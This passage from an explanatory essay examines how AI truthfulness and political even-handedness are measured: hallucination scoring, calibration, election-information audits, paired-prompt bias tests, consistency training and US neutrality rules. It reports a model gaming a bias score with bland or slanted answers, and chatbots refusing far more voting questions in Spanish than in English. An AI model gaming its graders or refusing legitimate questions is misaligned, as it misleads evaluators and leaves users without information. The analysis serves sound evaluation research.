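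The best policy depends on the penalty. A developer might choose a low penalty for film trivia and a much higher one for drug doses, where a wrong answer could kill someone.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including those where the model declined to answer. In the example, the best policy for k = 1 has a hallucination rate of 46%, because 17 of the 37 questions without a correct answer got a wrong one, even though the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. A high hallucination rate therefore shows that a model often guesses, but not necessarily that its confidence is poorly calibrated. The benchmark's main score also conflicts slightly with its instructions, because it rewards a guess with a 55% chance of being right, which the instructions discourage.

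### Scores in late 2026

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 follow with 48 and 46. When the first version came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the highest score was 4.8.

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but guessed much more often. The published scores and rates let us estimate what each model did and how the two would compare under other penalties.

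| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect | about 5% | about 22% |
| Score if k = 0 | about 59 | 68 |
| Score if k = 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if k = 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Claude would come first with any penalty below about 0.5, and Gemini with any larger one. The ranking therefore depends partly on a value judgement about how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The last row is also a little unfair to both models, because they might have guessed less if told the penalty was 3.

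Models vary widely in how often they guess. The lowest hallucination rate on the October list was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The questions changed after that, so the apparent rise to 59% may not be real.

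### Questions that never resolve

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. To measure it, evaluators can collect statements the model was 80% sure of and check whether about 80% were true. They can't do this for a question that nobody ever settles. The examiners never established whether the vaccine set off the Miami doctor's illness, so evaluators can't mark a model right or wrong for saying there was a 30% chance that it did.

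Evaluators can measure a model's calibration on other questions, preferably ones close to the unsettled question, because a model could be well calibrated about the weather and overconfident about economics. If the unsettled question is how minimum wages affect employment, they could ask the model to forecast teenage employment in a state that is about to raise its minimum wage. The outcome wouldn't settle the general question, but many such forecasts would show whether the model tends to be overconfident on the subject.

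They can also look for contradictions. If a model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and a 90% chance of being false, at least one of those numbers is wrong.

Good calibration overall can hide political bias. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 200 claims, 100 that help side A and 100 that help side B. If 80 of A's claims and 60 of B's turn out to be true, the total is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The model looks well calibrated, but its confidence was too low for A's claims and too high for B's. Evaluators should therefore check calibration separately for each side's claims.

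When a question can't be resolved, evaluators can score what a model says about expert opinion. Evans and colleagues suggest that a system could report the results of all surveys of economists on the minimum wage, or summarise the arguments. Suppose the only survey found that 40% of economists expected job losses, 35% did not and 25% were unsure. A model would be wrong to say that most of them expected job losses, whatever the true effect of the minimum wage.

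Evans and colleagues say "all surveys", which matters because a model that could pick among several might choose the one that best suited its argument. Readers might also want the model to tell them who took part. The misinformation researchers whom Altay and colleagues surveyed, for example, were overwhelmingly left of centre. Surveys also can't turn a value judgement, such as the right age to start mammograms, into a fact.

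### Errors that nobody disputes

Developers who penalised only clear falsehoods would still have plenty to correct. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an audit of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The auditors asked each product questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

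Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

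The project also tested attack lines against Democratic candidates, so critics may suspect it of favouring Democrats. But the deadline to register is the same for voters of both parties, and anyone can look it up.

Many of these errors would probably count as negligent falsehoods. Election offices publish the correct information, and the gap between ChatGPT and Claude suggests existing technology could have avoided many of the mistakes, provided the auditors tested each product in the form voters use. A penalty that rises with severity would also be much higher for a wrong election date than for an out-of-date detail that affects nobody's vote.

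Some error rates are less clear-cut. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reported in September on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. People can disagree about whether an answer is incomplete because that depends on how much they think it should include.

A voter who gets no answer from a chatbot may miss a deadline, just as one who gets a wrong answer may. In the audit, 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. AA-Omniscience would give all of these a zero, the same as any other unanswered question, so auditors should report refusals separately and for each language. A chatbot that isn't sure of a deadline could at least link to the election office.

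### True statements that mislead

The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the Miami doctor contained no false statement, so an AI system could write similar headlines without breaking a rule against stating falsehoods. This gap is serious if, as the Facebook study suggests, accurate but misleading content can change people's intentions more than falsehoods do.

Evans and colleagues reply that users can ask follow-up questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. A suspicious user might ask whether they would reach a very different view if they spent a day researching the subject themselves. A system that had been misleading the user would then have to admit it, state a clear falsehood or refuse to answer, and a refusal should itself arouse suspicion. In the *Tribune* case, a reader could ask whether investigators had found that the vaccine caused the death.

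Follow-up questions help only people who are already suspicious and are talking to the system. Someone who scrolls past an AI-written headline can't question it. Evans and colleagues also suggest training a model to ask follow-up questions automatically during testing. That would help evaluators expose systems that often mislead people, but it wouldn't correct a headline that people had already seen.

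Their method for ambiguous statements might catch some misleading ones. Evaluators would score the accuracy of each possible meaning and weight each score by how likely listeners are to understand the statement that way. Suppose half of the headline's readers took it literally (accuracy 1), 30% concluded that the vaccine had killed the doctor (0.5), and 20% concluded that it was too dangerous for healthy people (0.05). The weighted score would be 0.66, which meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.7. But Evans and colleagues designed this method for unclear wording. Applying it to everything a statement might suggest would bring back the argument about what the headline implies.

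### Caveats as an excuse

If caveats protect a system from penalties, it could say almost anything. Evans and colleagues would accept a system saying that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They argue that experts are sometimes wrong and someone has to be free to challenge them. But the same rule would let a chatbot argue at length that vaccines cause autism if it included a similar caveat.

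They expect constant caveats to irritate users, which would give developers a reason to leave the caveats out. That seems likely for ordinary users, but less so for someone who wants to hear that the Earth is flat. They also suggest that evaluators could require a system that contradicts the consensus to state what the consensus is. This is a better safeguard, though it would do little good if the caveat were buried as deep as Meta AI's was in NPR's test.

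A harder problem is that the rule penalises only overconfidence. A chatbot that said vaccines might or might not cause autism would escape any penalty, even though it made a settled question look open. Developers would need a separate way to discourage this, such as a calibration test on settled questions that marks a model down for being too doubtful as well as too sure.

### Who decides what is settled

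This approach depends on sorting settled questions from open ones. Evans and colleagues treat a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly. This definition is sensible, but someone still has to decide who has investigated thoroughly. Powerful interests have a stake in both the minimum wage debate, where the evidence is unclear, and the dispute over evolution and intelligent design, where it is clear. An evaluator who judged only by how fiercely people argue would treat both questions as open.

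They don't claim to have designed an institution that would always get this right. They want evaluators to hear evidence from the AI system's developer, explain at least some decisions in detail, treat many verdicts as provisional and keep reviewing them. If a penalised statement later proves true, the evaluators could reverse the penalty. Cheap automated checks would handle most statements, leaving enough money for panels of experts or juries of ordinary people to examine the hardest cases.

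The evaluators also need to understand the subject at least as well as the AI system. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions, which is much less true now. If evaluators can't check a claim, they must either penalise it, and perhaps lose something valuable, or trust the system.

Mistakes would at least do less harm than under a stricter rule. If evaluators wrongly treated an open question as settled, an AI system could still express the minority view with a caveat. Facebook, by contrast, removed people's posts when it made that mistake about the origin of COVID-19.

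This protection assumes that the evaluators follow their own rule. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the process and use it for censorship or propaganda. To reduce the risk, they would target only egregious falsehoods, encourage AI systems to suggest alternative views and avoid relying heavily on earlier verdicts. These measures would restrain well-meaning evaluators tempted to go too far, but would do much less to restrain a captured body, because it would also decide what counts as egregious. A body controlled by the Russian government could declare it settled that Russia did not bomb the theatre in Mariupol, and penalise any chatbot that said otherwise.

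Publishing every verdict with its evidence would make this kind of abuse easier to detect, but might not help anyone stop it. Several competing evaluators would be harder to capture than one, but developers could then choose the most lenient.

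## Requiring equal treatment of opposing sides

Any body that decides which questions are settled can make mistakes or fall under political control. Evaluators can rely less on such a body if they judge an AI system by how consistently it treats opposing sides. For example, if a model writes a persuasive essay for gun control and a grudging one for gun rights, anyone can see the difference without having a view about guns.

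Even-handedness means giving matched requests from opposing political sides the same quality of treatment. Unequal treatment rarely shows in a single answer, so evaluators need to compare answers in pairs. A caveat about the drawbacks of gun control is reasonable by itself, and suggests bias only if the model leaves out the equivalent caveat when someone asks about gun rights. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley, compares this to a person who says they hate cats. The remark doesn't show a bias against cats if that person dislikes all animals equally.

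### How the tests work

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tested six models with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics in American politics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers as "A is better", "B is better" or "similarly helpful". According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair passed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5.

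Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 97% of pairs, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as tied. GPT-5 and Gemini ran under slightly different conditions, without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before each conversation).

A pass rate doesn't show which side a model favours. If a model passes 90 of 100 pairs, the ten failures might be split evenly between the two sides, or all ten might disadvantage conservatives. The grader's choices between A and B contain this information, so developers could easily publish it. A model could also pass by refusing both requests, which is one reason to count refusals separately, as Anthropic does.

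OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores each answer separately. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier OpenAI models.

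Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones. But the paired questions differ in more than their political slant. One liberal question asks why the US is funding "racist border militarization" while children die. Its conservative counterpart says the country is being invaded and asks why the US doesn't use the military. If the liberal questions were more provocative, they could have produced the gap even in a model with no political leaning.

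OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. As with the low estimates of misinformation, this figure depends on which responses are counted in the denominator. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, an overall rate just under 0.01% could mean that almost 10% of the political responses were biased.

### Training a model to be consistent

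Phan and colleagues built a test and a training method called Political Consistency Training. Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. The model must respond to identically worded requests to praise and criticise each subject.

Two AI judges then score the answers. The sentiment judge reads the paired answers together and looks for differences in rhetoric, such as heavier hedging about one subject. The helpfulness judge reads each answer alone and rates how well it does what the user asked.

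A model can game either score if that score is the only one used. It can get a good sentiment score by answering every request with a bland, unhelpful paragraph about both sides, or a good helpfulness score by enthusiastically adopting the slant of every request, which manipulates users. Phan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7. Its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

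"Helpfulness consistency" is the average helpfulness of all the answers, so despite its name it doesn't compare the two sides. A model that was fully helpful to the left and useless to the right would score 50%, the same as one that was half helpful to everyone. Anthropic's measure would distinguish between the two models.

The team trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. Half of the prompts asked how good or bad a left- or right-wing position, policy or figure was, and the model earned rewards for helpful answers. The other half simply asked about a topic. For these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two reference answers, called anchors, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. It then judged where Qwen's answer fell between them. The reward for these prompts was:

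reward = balance mark × helpfulness mark

| Answer | Balance mark | Helpfulness mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but sitting on the fence | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but useless | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The marks are multiplied, so a useless answer scores zero however balanced it is, and an informative answer with a slight slant scores higher than a noncommittal one.

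After training, the team used GPT-5.5 as the judge, so that Qwen would not be marked by the model that had trained it.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

Qwen also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's pairs, which are worded quite differently from the training prompts. This suggests that it had learned something more general than how to answer those prompts. The comparison with larger models is less informative, because their developers had not trained them on this method. The sentiment score of 61.5% means that the judge still found plenty of uneven rhetoric.

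### Guns and vaccines

One of the 50 pairs is "Gun Control" and "Second Amendment Rights". Suppose one user asks for the case for stricter gun laws and another asks for the case against them. A model should give both users relevant studies, the best arguments and a similar number of caveats. Symmetry is a good standard here because both sides have serious arguments and much of the disagreement is about how to weigh safety against liberty.

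Equal treatment doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. A model that invented one statistic for each side's essay would treat the sides equally, so evaluators would still need to check its facts.

Now suppose the two requests are for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and one arguing that they don't. An accurate model can cite extensive research for the second essay, but only discredited work and anecdotes for the first. A grader looking for equally strong evidence in both essays would fail the pair. To pass, the model would have to exaggerate the evidence for a link or play down the evidence against it. Critics call this false balance, which means presenting a fringe view and a consensus view as equally valid.

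The reward in Political Consistency Training could encourage false balance if such a topic were in the training data. Suppose one anchor stated that there was no link and the other suggested there might be one. An informative answer halfway between them, implying that scientists are still divided, could earn 12, while an accurate answer would earn 6 or 3 because it is much closer to the first anchor.

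Phan and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing purely scientific topics with no policy dimension and including false balance in the list of biases they gave the judge. They also say that their method leaves consensus positions alone. But vaccination could get through the filter, because governments can require it, which gives it a policy dimension. The judge can detect false balance only if it correctly identifies which questions are settled. The paper's main results don't include a test of factual accuracy, which would be useful, especially because the training affected answers well beyond the prompts it used.

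Evaluators can still test answers about vaccines for consistency if they vary the person asking instead of the claim. A user who fears vaccines and a user who trusts them should get the same facts. OpenAI takes this approach, allowing a model to mirror a user's tone but not to change its reasoning or the facts it relies on.

They can also pair falsehoods that appeal to different sides. For example, they could pair the claim that fraud decided the 2020 US election with the claim that Russian hackers changed vote counts in 2016. There is no good evidence for either, so a consistent model should correct both equally firmly. The comparison would catch a model that is strict with only one party's falsehoods. But someone first has to establish that the two claims are about equally unfounded, so the test still needs a ground truth.

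### What developers tell their models

Developers' rules on even-handedness make exceptions for settled questions. Anthropic says Claude should avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. Claude should also try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but stay accurate on every topic. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default, but lets users ask for a one-sided explanation. It counts one-sided coverage as bias only where there are several "legitimate viewpoints".

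These exceptions avoid false balance about vaccines, but they also require the company to decide where consensus exists and which viewpoints are legitimate. The rule against overconfidence on open questions depends on the same decision. "Moral consensus" is especially hard to establish because evidence cannot settle it.

One character trait Anthropic has used in training describes answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This can conflict with accuracy, because a model can seem partisan just by making a true statement that people associate with one party. A model that learned the trait too well might soften such a statement or leave it out. Anthropic calls this training experimental and separately requires accuracy, but a paired-prompt test wouldn't necessarily show whether a model had put the trait ahead of accuracy.

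The rules also don't cover every product built on these models. Businesses that use Claude through its developer interface can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy.

### Who chooses the pairs

A paired test assumes that the two subjects deserve similar treatment. That is plausible for Obama and Reagan, both two-term presidents, but less so for some of the other pairs Phan and colleagues chose, such as empathy and logic, or affirmative action and meritocracy. Few people oppose meritocracy in the abstract, so it is easier to praise than affirmative action, which is a specific and disputed policy.

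Another pair treats "Systemic Racism" as the left-wing counterpart of "Rugged Individualism". The left condemns systemic racism, but the test applies the same templates to every subject, so the model must argue that both systemic racism and rugged individualism are good. A model that argued more willingly for rugged individualism would appear biased against the left. One pair in 50 can't explain an improvement of 40 percentage points, but it could affect a close ranking.

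A similar problem arises when the two sides are people. The judge's list of biases includes giving one side a higher ratio of good points to bad. If one politician had committed more crimes than another, an accurate account of the two would count as unbalanced under this criterion.

The choice of topics matters too. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the major American parties. Anthropic also concentrated on American politics, as did Phan and colleagues. Such tests may leave out views that neither party holds. Anthropic weights every topic equally but acknowledges that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics that matter most to the public. With equal weights, a model could treat dozens of minor issues fairly, fail on abortion and immigration, and still score well.

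Developers could make the choice less arbitrary by asking people from each side to propose pairs and keeping only those that both sides consider fair. This would be a form of bridging and would probably exclude many of the most divisive comparisons.

### AI judges with leanings of their own

All three tests use AI models as graders, and each of the two companies used its own model. Models may give higher grades to writing that resembles their own. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), which used Anthropic's pairs, warns that this may have inflated its results, because one Claude model wrote the training examples and another graded the answers.

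Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs. But most pairs were even-handed, and the kappa of 0.55 implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. Human graders agreed 85% of the time in a similar exercise, so people may not be more reliable.

The graders differed most when grading Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely said the issue was complex, or in which one side got a noticeably better argument, while Claude failed them. The graders mainly differed on how similar two answers have to be, and they could do so without any political leaning.

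Phan and colleagues had four models from different companies score the answers. The trained Qwen model had the highest average under every judge, though its sentiment score varied from 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro to 61.5% with GPT-5.5. As with fact-checkers, the judges' agreement can't rule out a bias they all share, which would be harder to detect than one judge's bias.

Biased anchors would do more damage, because they define what counts as balanced. Suppose the left-wing anchor sits 4 points left of centre and the right-wing anchor only 2 points to the right. The midpoint is then 1 point left of centre, and training moves the model towards it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked four models as possible sources of anchors. In 55% of GPT-5.5's pairs, the left and right versions differed little or not at all. GPT-5.5 also refused or reversed the right-wing slant in 1.9% of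 cases, mostly on race and identity, but never the left-wing one. They chose Gemini, which produced usable pairs 97.6% of the time. But an AI judge did this checking too, so the audit may have missed a leaning the judge shared with Gemini.

People from both parties could write some anchors by hand and rate a sample of answers, just as the politically balanced panel rated news sites in the study of Twitter suspensions. Evaluators could also test the judges directly by adding the same number of loaded words to two equally fair answers and checking whether each judge penalises both equally.

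### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government now requires the language models it buys to be neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for these models. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply them. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", means developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

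Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must make the principles a condition of new contracts and be able to terminate a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Vought's guidance lets agencies request evidence such as tests with pairs of political prompts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and it doesn't apply to national security systems.

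The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how the wording can change in practice. Under its standard clause, a system must not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This clause applies to the result even if the developer didn't intend it, whereas the original principle covers what developers do intentionally. Read literally, "viewpoint" would include the view that vaccines cause autism. The clause also requires factual and accurate outputs, and a sensible official would presumably give accuracy priority, but the text doesn't specify which principle prevails.

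Contractors must test for bias using test suites that the government approves, and can lose payment if they don't fix problems. An administration that belongs to one of the two sides therefore has some say in which pairs are used. A future administration could use the same clause with different pairs. Companies also have a commercial reason to look neutral to whoever is in power. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

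### State laws and "truthful outputs"

The administration also wants to stop states from requiring changes to what models produce. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require alterations to models' "truthful outputs". The FTC published a proposal on 1 July 2026. As Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains, the FTC argues that consumers expect AI systems to aim for truth and accuracy. A company that steers its system towards another goal without clearly telling consumers may therefore be deceiving them.

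The main target was a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI output that leads to unfair decisions about particular groups. The FTC (2026) claimed that the law appeared to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological goals. But Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that Colorado had already repealed those rules. The revised law focuses more on the real-world outcomes of AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026).

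"Truthful" is also an awkward standard for many of the decisions such laws cover. For example, a state might require a developer to change how its model ranks job applicants because the ranking disadvantages one group. The original ranking may have been a good or bad prediction, but it wasn't a true statement in the way that "vaccines don't cause autism" is.

Critics with quite different politics objected to the proposal. The digital rights organisation EFF (2026) argued in a joint comment with two other campaign groups that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by having the FTC decide which outputs are accurate enough. The International Center for Law & Economics doubted that AI companies had made the kind of misleading promises a deception case usually needs. It also pointed out that companies can generally obey both the state laws and the federal one, which weakens the claim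 that the laws conflict.

The FTC stopped taking comments on 31 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

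## Whether training for truth tilts a model politically

The US government's purchasing rules require a model to be both truthful and politically neutral, which assumes the two goals are compatible. One way to test this is to train a model to prefer true statements on uncontroversial subjects, then check whether it also prefers one side's political statements.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to favour true statements. Developers use reward models to score another model's answers during training. Most of the team's reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. The models were small and are now old, and the team could not find the cause of the tilt.

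### Training on facts, testing on politics

The team started with three versions of Pythia, an open language model from 2023. The largest had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They trained each version separately on four datasets: TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, FEVER's claims based on Wikipedia, SciQ's science questions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote. Each training example paired a true answer with a false one, and the model learned to score the true one higher.

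For the political test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement called for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning statement called for less to encourage innovation and growth. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statements that lacked a political position or leaned the opposite way from what was intended.

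The team trained models of three sizes on four datasets, with five runs per combination, each on a different split of the data. Left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size.

The gap also varied by topic. Each figure below is the overall gap that Fulay and colleagues estimated plus their adjustment for that topic. The units are arbitrary, so the figures are useful only for comparing topics.

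| Topic | Side with the higher average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Left | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | Left | 0.11 |
| Immigration | Left | 0.10 |
| Climate change | Left | 0.07 |
| Minimum wage | Left | 0.01 |
| Taxation | Right | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right | 0.15 |

If a developer trained a chatbot with one of these reward models, a left-leaning answer about unions would tend to earn a small bonus unrelated to accuracy. Fulay and colleagues didn't train a chatbot this way, so they can't say how much of the lean would carry over.

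Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left when tested. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes the lean of such models to the usual goals of making a model helpful, honest and harmless, which it argues contain norms that overlap with left-wing principles. But the models trained only on facts were not trained on examples of harmless behaviour, so their lean needs some other explanation.

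### Evidence from later models

Later studies have tested related questions without repeating the experiment. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared popular language models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that matches voters to parties. The models leaned towards left-wing parties, and the larger models leaned most strongly. This fits the size effect in Pythia, but the study measured the opinions of finished models, which developers had trained for many things besides truth.

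*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset, changed models' scores on a popular political quiz, but the political content of the dataset made no distinct difference. If almost any extra training can move a model's political scores, the lean in models trained for truth might come from the training process itself rather than from the focus on truth.

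As a control, researchers could train the same Pythia models on the same pairs but choose at random which answer in each pair to reward. If those models also leaned left, learning to prefer the truth could not be the reason.

Developers cannot assume that better reward models will be less biased. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found that models with higher benchmark scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes. The study did not examine party politics.

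### Political content and writing style

The lean is unlikely to come from the most obvious source, political material in the supposedly neutral datasets. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the others, including 35 SciQ items about climate change. They removed this material before training the models, and the lean still appeared, though the search may have missed a few items.

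Writing style is harder to rule out as a cause. Suppose that false statements in the training data often contain "not", and so do right-leaning statements in the political test. A model could learn to give statements containing "not" lower scores, and so appear politically biased without having learned anything about politics.

To check for this, the team trained a much simpler program that used only single words and two- or three-word sequences. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, this program showed a political lean similar to that of the language models, so style is probably the best explanation for that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results were not clearly related to those of the language models.

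That counts against simple word patterns as the main cause, but a sequence of three words can't capture tone. In one of the political pairs, the left-leaning statement is a promise that clean energy will bring jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one is a complaint that subsidies waste taxpayers' money. A model that had learned to prefer upbeat statements would choose the first. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that the generated statements may differ systematically in style. If people from both parties rewrote a sample of pairs in the same tone, researchers could check whether the gap remains.

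### What models learn before anyone trains them for truth

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, and in doing so learns which ideas and ways of writing tend to occur together. If left-leaning opinions often appear in the same kinds of documents as textbook facts, then training the model to favour textbook facts could also raise its scores for those opinions. Larger models learn more of these associations, which might explain why they lean further left.

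Fulay and colleagues mention pretraining as a possible influence, but their controls don't test it. Some of the best evidence comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), which sampled documents from the training data of three families of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The highest ratio was in a fine-tuning dataset, where only 2.6% of the documents were political.

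About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, leaned left and 1.8% leaned right. Two AI models classified the documents. On a test set of news articles, they missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

The team then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, but for Pythia it was 0.66. With only eight issues and many unusable answers, the Pythia figure could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore weakest for the models that Fulay and colleagues used. Ceron and colleagues also stress that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

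Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, come closer to showing cause. They trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, and the reward models kept some of the values of the model they started from. In an earlier example from the same line of research, two reward models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The same developer had trained both on the same data, but the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favoured versions of "Freedom". These differences are in values rather than party loyalty, but they show that reward training doesn't erase what a model has already learned.

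A left-right scale may also be too simple to describe what models absorb. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten models predicted the words of party manifestos and speeches. Across ten languages, the models predicted social democratic manifestos best and nationalist ones worst, but they usually predicted conservative parties better than far-left ones. In Portugal, the radical left and the far right were among the hardest to predict. Results were almost the same before and after fine-tuning, which again suggests that the pattern comes from pretraining.

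### Whether one side is right more often

The remaining explanation is that one side's claims are more accurate, so a model that learns to prefer the truth will tend to prefer that side. The economist Paul Krugman makes a version of this argument in *The Road to MechaHitler*. He thinks language models mostly summarise what experts believe, and that Republicans see the answers as left-wing because their party has rejected expert views on subjects such as climate and economic policy.

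This could well explain why a chatbot's factual answers seem to favour Democrats, particularly since several studies have found that American conservatives share more links to low-quality sites. But it fits Fulay and colleagues' results less well. Most of their example statements are about what the government should do, which evidence alone can't settle. If accuracy explained the scores, we would also expect a particularly large gap on climate change, where the science is settled, but the gap on labour unions was more than three times as large.

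Training for accuracy could still tilt a model politically in an indirect way. Suppose people who accept climate science also tend to support unions, and a model learns in pretraining that the two views go together. Training it to favour accurate claims about the climate might then also raise its scores for pro-union statements, even though it would have no factual basis for preferring them. Fulay and colleagues' controls can't exclude this, because removing climate questions from the training data doesn't remove the association.

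Developers therefore need to test factual claims and value judgements separately. If a model's view of unions is slanted, they can target the uneven treatment directly, with methods such as training on matched prompts, rather than make the model less accurate about the climate.

### Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers

Users don't see a reward model's scores, but anyone on X can reply to a post and tag Grok or Perplexity to ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, who also studied the politics of Community Notes, collected about 1.67 million of these requests in English from February to September 2025 for *@Grok Is This True?* (2026).

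People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate than Democrats'. A left-wing developer would be an odd explanation for Grok's ratings, since Elon Musk, whose company makes it, had tried to make it less "politically correct", as Krugman notes.

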